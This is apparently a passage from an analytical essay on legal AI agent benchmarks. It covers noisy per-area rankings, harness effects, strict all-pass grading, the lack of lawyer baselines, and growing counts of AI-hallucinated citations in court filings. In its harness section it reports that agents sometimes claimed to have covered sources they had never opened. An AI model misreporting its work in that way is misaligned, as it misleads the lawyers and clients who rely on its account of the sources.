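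This pattern rests on very few tasks. The published percentages fit a set of 120 tasks, which would give each group about 40. GPT-5.5 led one group despite completing only 2.1% of tasks overall, or two or three. Opus 4.7 completed eight or nine and Sonnet 4.6 six or seven. If either had completed one or two more tasks in GPT-5.5's group, the leader could have changed. Harvey also doesn't say whether it chose the groups before seeing the scores.

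The public tasks allow a better comparison because they average about 52 per area. Geng and Liu report that on these tasks Sonnet 4.6 met a larger share of the criteria than GPT-5.5 in 22 of the 24 areas. Sonnet was ahead by 76.5% to 69.8% in work for emerging companies, which belonged to the group GPT-5.5 had led. This doesn't refute Harvey's finding, because the two models used different harnesses and the share of criteria met is a different measure from tasks completed. But it suggests that the differences between areas may be due more to chance than to specialized ability.

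The private set can't settle the matter for newer models either, because it has only five tasks per practice area. Each task changes a model's score in an area by 20 percentage points. If a model had a 27% chance of completing each task, we would expect it, by luck alone, to complete none in about five of the 24 areas and at least three of the five tasks in about three others.

Some areas seem easier than others. In Vals AI's results, the completion rate averaged over all 44 models was highest for energy and natural resources, at 30.5%, compared with about 12% overall. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also both did best in energy on the public tasks. Geng and Liu warn that areas differ in their documents and rubrics, so the higher scores may reflect easier tasks rather than better knowledge of energy law.

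The model's breadth looks better when measured by criterion pass rates. Gemini 4 Argon met at least 96% of the criteria in each of ten areas that Vals AI lists, from trusts to corporate mergers. Its unweighted average across the other fourteen areas was about 95.6%. This is good evidence of competence in many fields of large-firm practice.

Harvey's 24 practice areas, however, leave out ordinary criminal defense and family law, and models have done poorly in family law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen agents 413 research questions from eight areas of American law, with about nine criteria per question. On average, the agents gave completely correct answers to 44.2% of health law questions and 14.9% of family law questions. The best model in the hardest area reached 24.4%.

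LAB's folders are also small, with a median of seven documents. In a more recent test by Harvey, LAB Diligence, a single task can involve 80 million tokens (word fragments). No model or standard coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Letting a main agent delegate reading to helpers raised the figure to 46.1%, and training the main agent to delegate raised it to 60.1%. Pereyra and Grupen (2026) have since added to *LAB* an invented law firm with 266 client matters and 9,288 files. An agent that works well on seven documents may still do poorly on an archive of this size.

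### Rankings that depend on the setup

Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest general-purpose models available, yet it completed only 5.0% of the tasks in Vals AI's results, ranking 37th out of 44. Its two predecessors led the *LegalBench* ranking in October, though the scores there were close together. On LAB, the 22-point gap between Fable and Gemini 4 Argon is far too large to be due to chance.

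The harness is probably one reason scores differ. Geng and Liu ran GPT-5.4-mini in four ways, and the share of criteria it met rose from 56.5% with direct prompting to 82.0% with their own harness. Nguyen and Reilly found in *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)* that the harness mattered more than the training method for a small legal agent. The best harness also varies by model. On a separate set of corporate law tasks, Harvey found that changing the harness raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%.

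But Fable 5.2 also scored modestly with a different harness and different judges. Artificial Analysis gave it 7.2%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable met 91.0% of the criteria, compared with Astra's 93.8%, and had 0.75 material hallucinations per task, compared with Astra's 0.06. Each panel of judges included a Claude model, so bias against Claude's style is unlikely to explain the scores. Fable probably does omit or invent more in these assignments, but we can't tell why from the scores alone.

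The rule about hallucinations explains another disagreement more clearly. Meta's Wonder beat GPT-6.2 Astra in Vals AI's results, by 23.8% to 16.3%. In Artificial Analysis's results, Wonder again met more of the criteria but lost overall, by 10.0% to 15.0%, because it averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per task. A rubric that lists what a memo must contain may give full marks to a memo that also contains an invented fact. Astra's document would often be safer for a client.

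The order at the top of the ranking is partly luck. Gemini 4 Argon completed only two or three more tasks than the runner-up, Muse Ember. With 120 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two such models is about 10 points, so the top eleven models are hard to tell apart.

Harvey has also shown that a model can get better at completing assignments without gaining legal knowledge. It trained Kimi K3, an open model, on about 1,750 tasks resembling LAB's. The trained model, Tenet, completed almost twice as many private tasks as before, a gain of 9 percentage points, but performed about the same on *LegalBench* and other tests of legal knowledge. Tenet also improved on two agent tests, for corporate law and contract negotiation, that were not part of its training. This looks like transfer between kinds of legal work, but the model may instead have learned a general habit of reading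 files thoroughly. Harvey did not test that possibility by training a copy on an equal number of non-legal assignments.

### What agents did while they worked

An agent trace is a record of the actions an agent took, such as opening a file, searching, writing and editing. Grupen and colleagues compared the traces with the results:

| Behavior | Associated difference in all-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Checked the draft and then revised it | +1.5 points |
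| Ran any check after drafting | +0.8 |
| Read over 90% of the documents before drafting | +0.4 |
| Made five or more tool calls at once | −0.5 |
| Drafted without later checking or revising | −1.2 |

These differences are large relative to the scores, since the five models named in the first results completed about 4% of tasks on average. But the comparison doesn't show that checking caused the success. Opus 4.7 checked and revised its work most visibly and was also the best model, so the differences may partly reflect which model did the work. Harvey could separate the effect of checking from the effect of the model by comparing runs of the same model on the same task.

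Geng and Liu's study is closer to an experiment, because they kept the model fixed and changed the harness. Without their additions, GPT-5.5 spent nearly all its actions reading files, then typically wrote its document in one pass. Agents sometimes reported covering sources they had never opened. The new harness, Parthenon, supplied written procedures and required checks of dates, figures and citations, as well as checks for missing sections. With Parthenon, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of the criteria, up from 79.8%, and completed 137 tasks, up from 47.

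By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 met 90.2% of the criteria with Parthenon, up from 82.8%, but completed only two more tasks (150 instead of 148). Most of the documents that the checks repaired still had other faults.

Parthenon also changed much more than checking. Its library has 1,251 procedures, as many as there are tasks, and Geng and Liu developed it on the same collection they used for testing. They removed facts and answers specific to individual tasks, but the model may still learn what to look for from a procedure written for the same kind of assignment. A fairer test would use kinds of assignment that had no written procedure.

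Taking more turns did not by itself make agents more accurate. On the research questions set by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of the thirteen agents, about 12 per question, and had the highest share of completely correct answers, 42.9%. Kimi K2.6 took about 100 turns per question and got 15.5% completely correct. The better agents spent their turns reading and verifying authorities instead of repeating searches. Without tools, Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7%, so its success depended heavily on finding and reading the law.

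All the agents did worse when a question required them to reconcile several authorities. On average, they answered 20.4% of these questions completely correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others, and the difference remained after adjusting for the number of criteria and sources. This is some of the more direct evidence that combining legal materials is hard for agents, though these questions may also involve more difficult law.

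### Strict grading and the missing lawyers

A memo that meets 57 criteria out of 60 gets the same score as a blank page. Critics can fairly say that this scoring hides a lot of useful work. Harvey replies that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", because one of the other two could change the price of the deal.

The strength of this reply depends on what the agents miss. In Geng and Liu's analysis of GPT-5.5, about 40% of the failed criteria involved missing facts or wrong numbers or dates, and less than a tenth involved the form of the document. Drozdov and colleagues found that about 41% of failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria. Many of the failures are therefore serious. Still, a supervising lawyer can correct three omissions much faster than she can write the memo, if she can find them without rereading the whole file. Sensibly,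 Artificial Analysis now also reports how often a document misses at most one or two criteria.

With 60 criteria, a judge that wrongly failed 1% of them at random would reject about 45% of perfect memos. Vals AI averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reduces the influence of each model but can't correct a mistake they share.

Lawyers also disagree when grading against criteria. When three attorneys graded the same research answers for Drozdov and colleagues, their agreement on individual criteria was only 83.4%. The model judge agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4%, so it was at least as consistent with them as they were with each other. This strongly supports using model judges for that test, but it may not apply to LAB, where the documents are longer and the judges are different.

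The more serious gap is that none of the LAB results described here includes scores for lawyers who did the same assignments under the same conditions. If each task had 60 criteria and a good associate had an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, she would meet all of them on only about 30% of tasks, about the same as Gemini 4 Argon. An associate's first draft also normally goes to a partner, who sends it back with corrections. A completion rate of 27% might therefore be poor, ordinary or excellent by professional standards.

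Harvey could answer this objection by paying lawyers to do a sample of the tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes an earlier study that tested five legal AI tools on seven tasks and included a control group of independent lawyers. Until someone does this for LAB, its scores can be used to compare agents with each other and with Harvey's standard, but not with lawyers.

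### Fabricated citations in court filings

In legal practice, the best-documented failures are invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

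*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded the records. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases that month.

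Vaquill counted more American entries for people representing themselves (885) than for lawyers (587). The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures can't show whether models are becoming less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Suppose lawyers use AI in 10,000 filings one year and 2% contain a fake case, then use it in 100,000 filings the next year and 0.4% contain one. Incidents would double from 200 to 400 even though the error rate fell by 80%. AI use has been spreading. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. How much AI is used in the courts is uncertain, as the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* suggests.

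The count also includes a fake case only if an opponent or a judge notices it and the court discusses it in a decision. More vigilant courts would produce more entries even if filings stayed the same, and a fake citation in a letter to a landlord would probably never appear. The records usually don't identify the model either. In about four-fifths of the American entries involving lawyers, the tool is only implied or unidentified, so an obsolete free chatbot and a new legal product may look the same.

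The incidents show that some people file AI output without checking it, and that this continued long after the *Mata* case became famous. That is a good reason for courts and law firms to require checks. The incidents are evidence about how people use the tools as much as about what the tools can do.

Judging capability requires the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. Across the 120 LAB tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra produced about seven material hallucinations (0.06 per task) and Fable 5.2 produced about 90 (0.75 per task). The hallucinations Artificial Analysis counts are departures from the supplied documents, which are a different fault from inventing a precedent. In legal research, Drozdov and colleagues found that 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed a source check because a link was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority.
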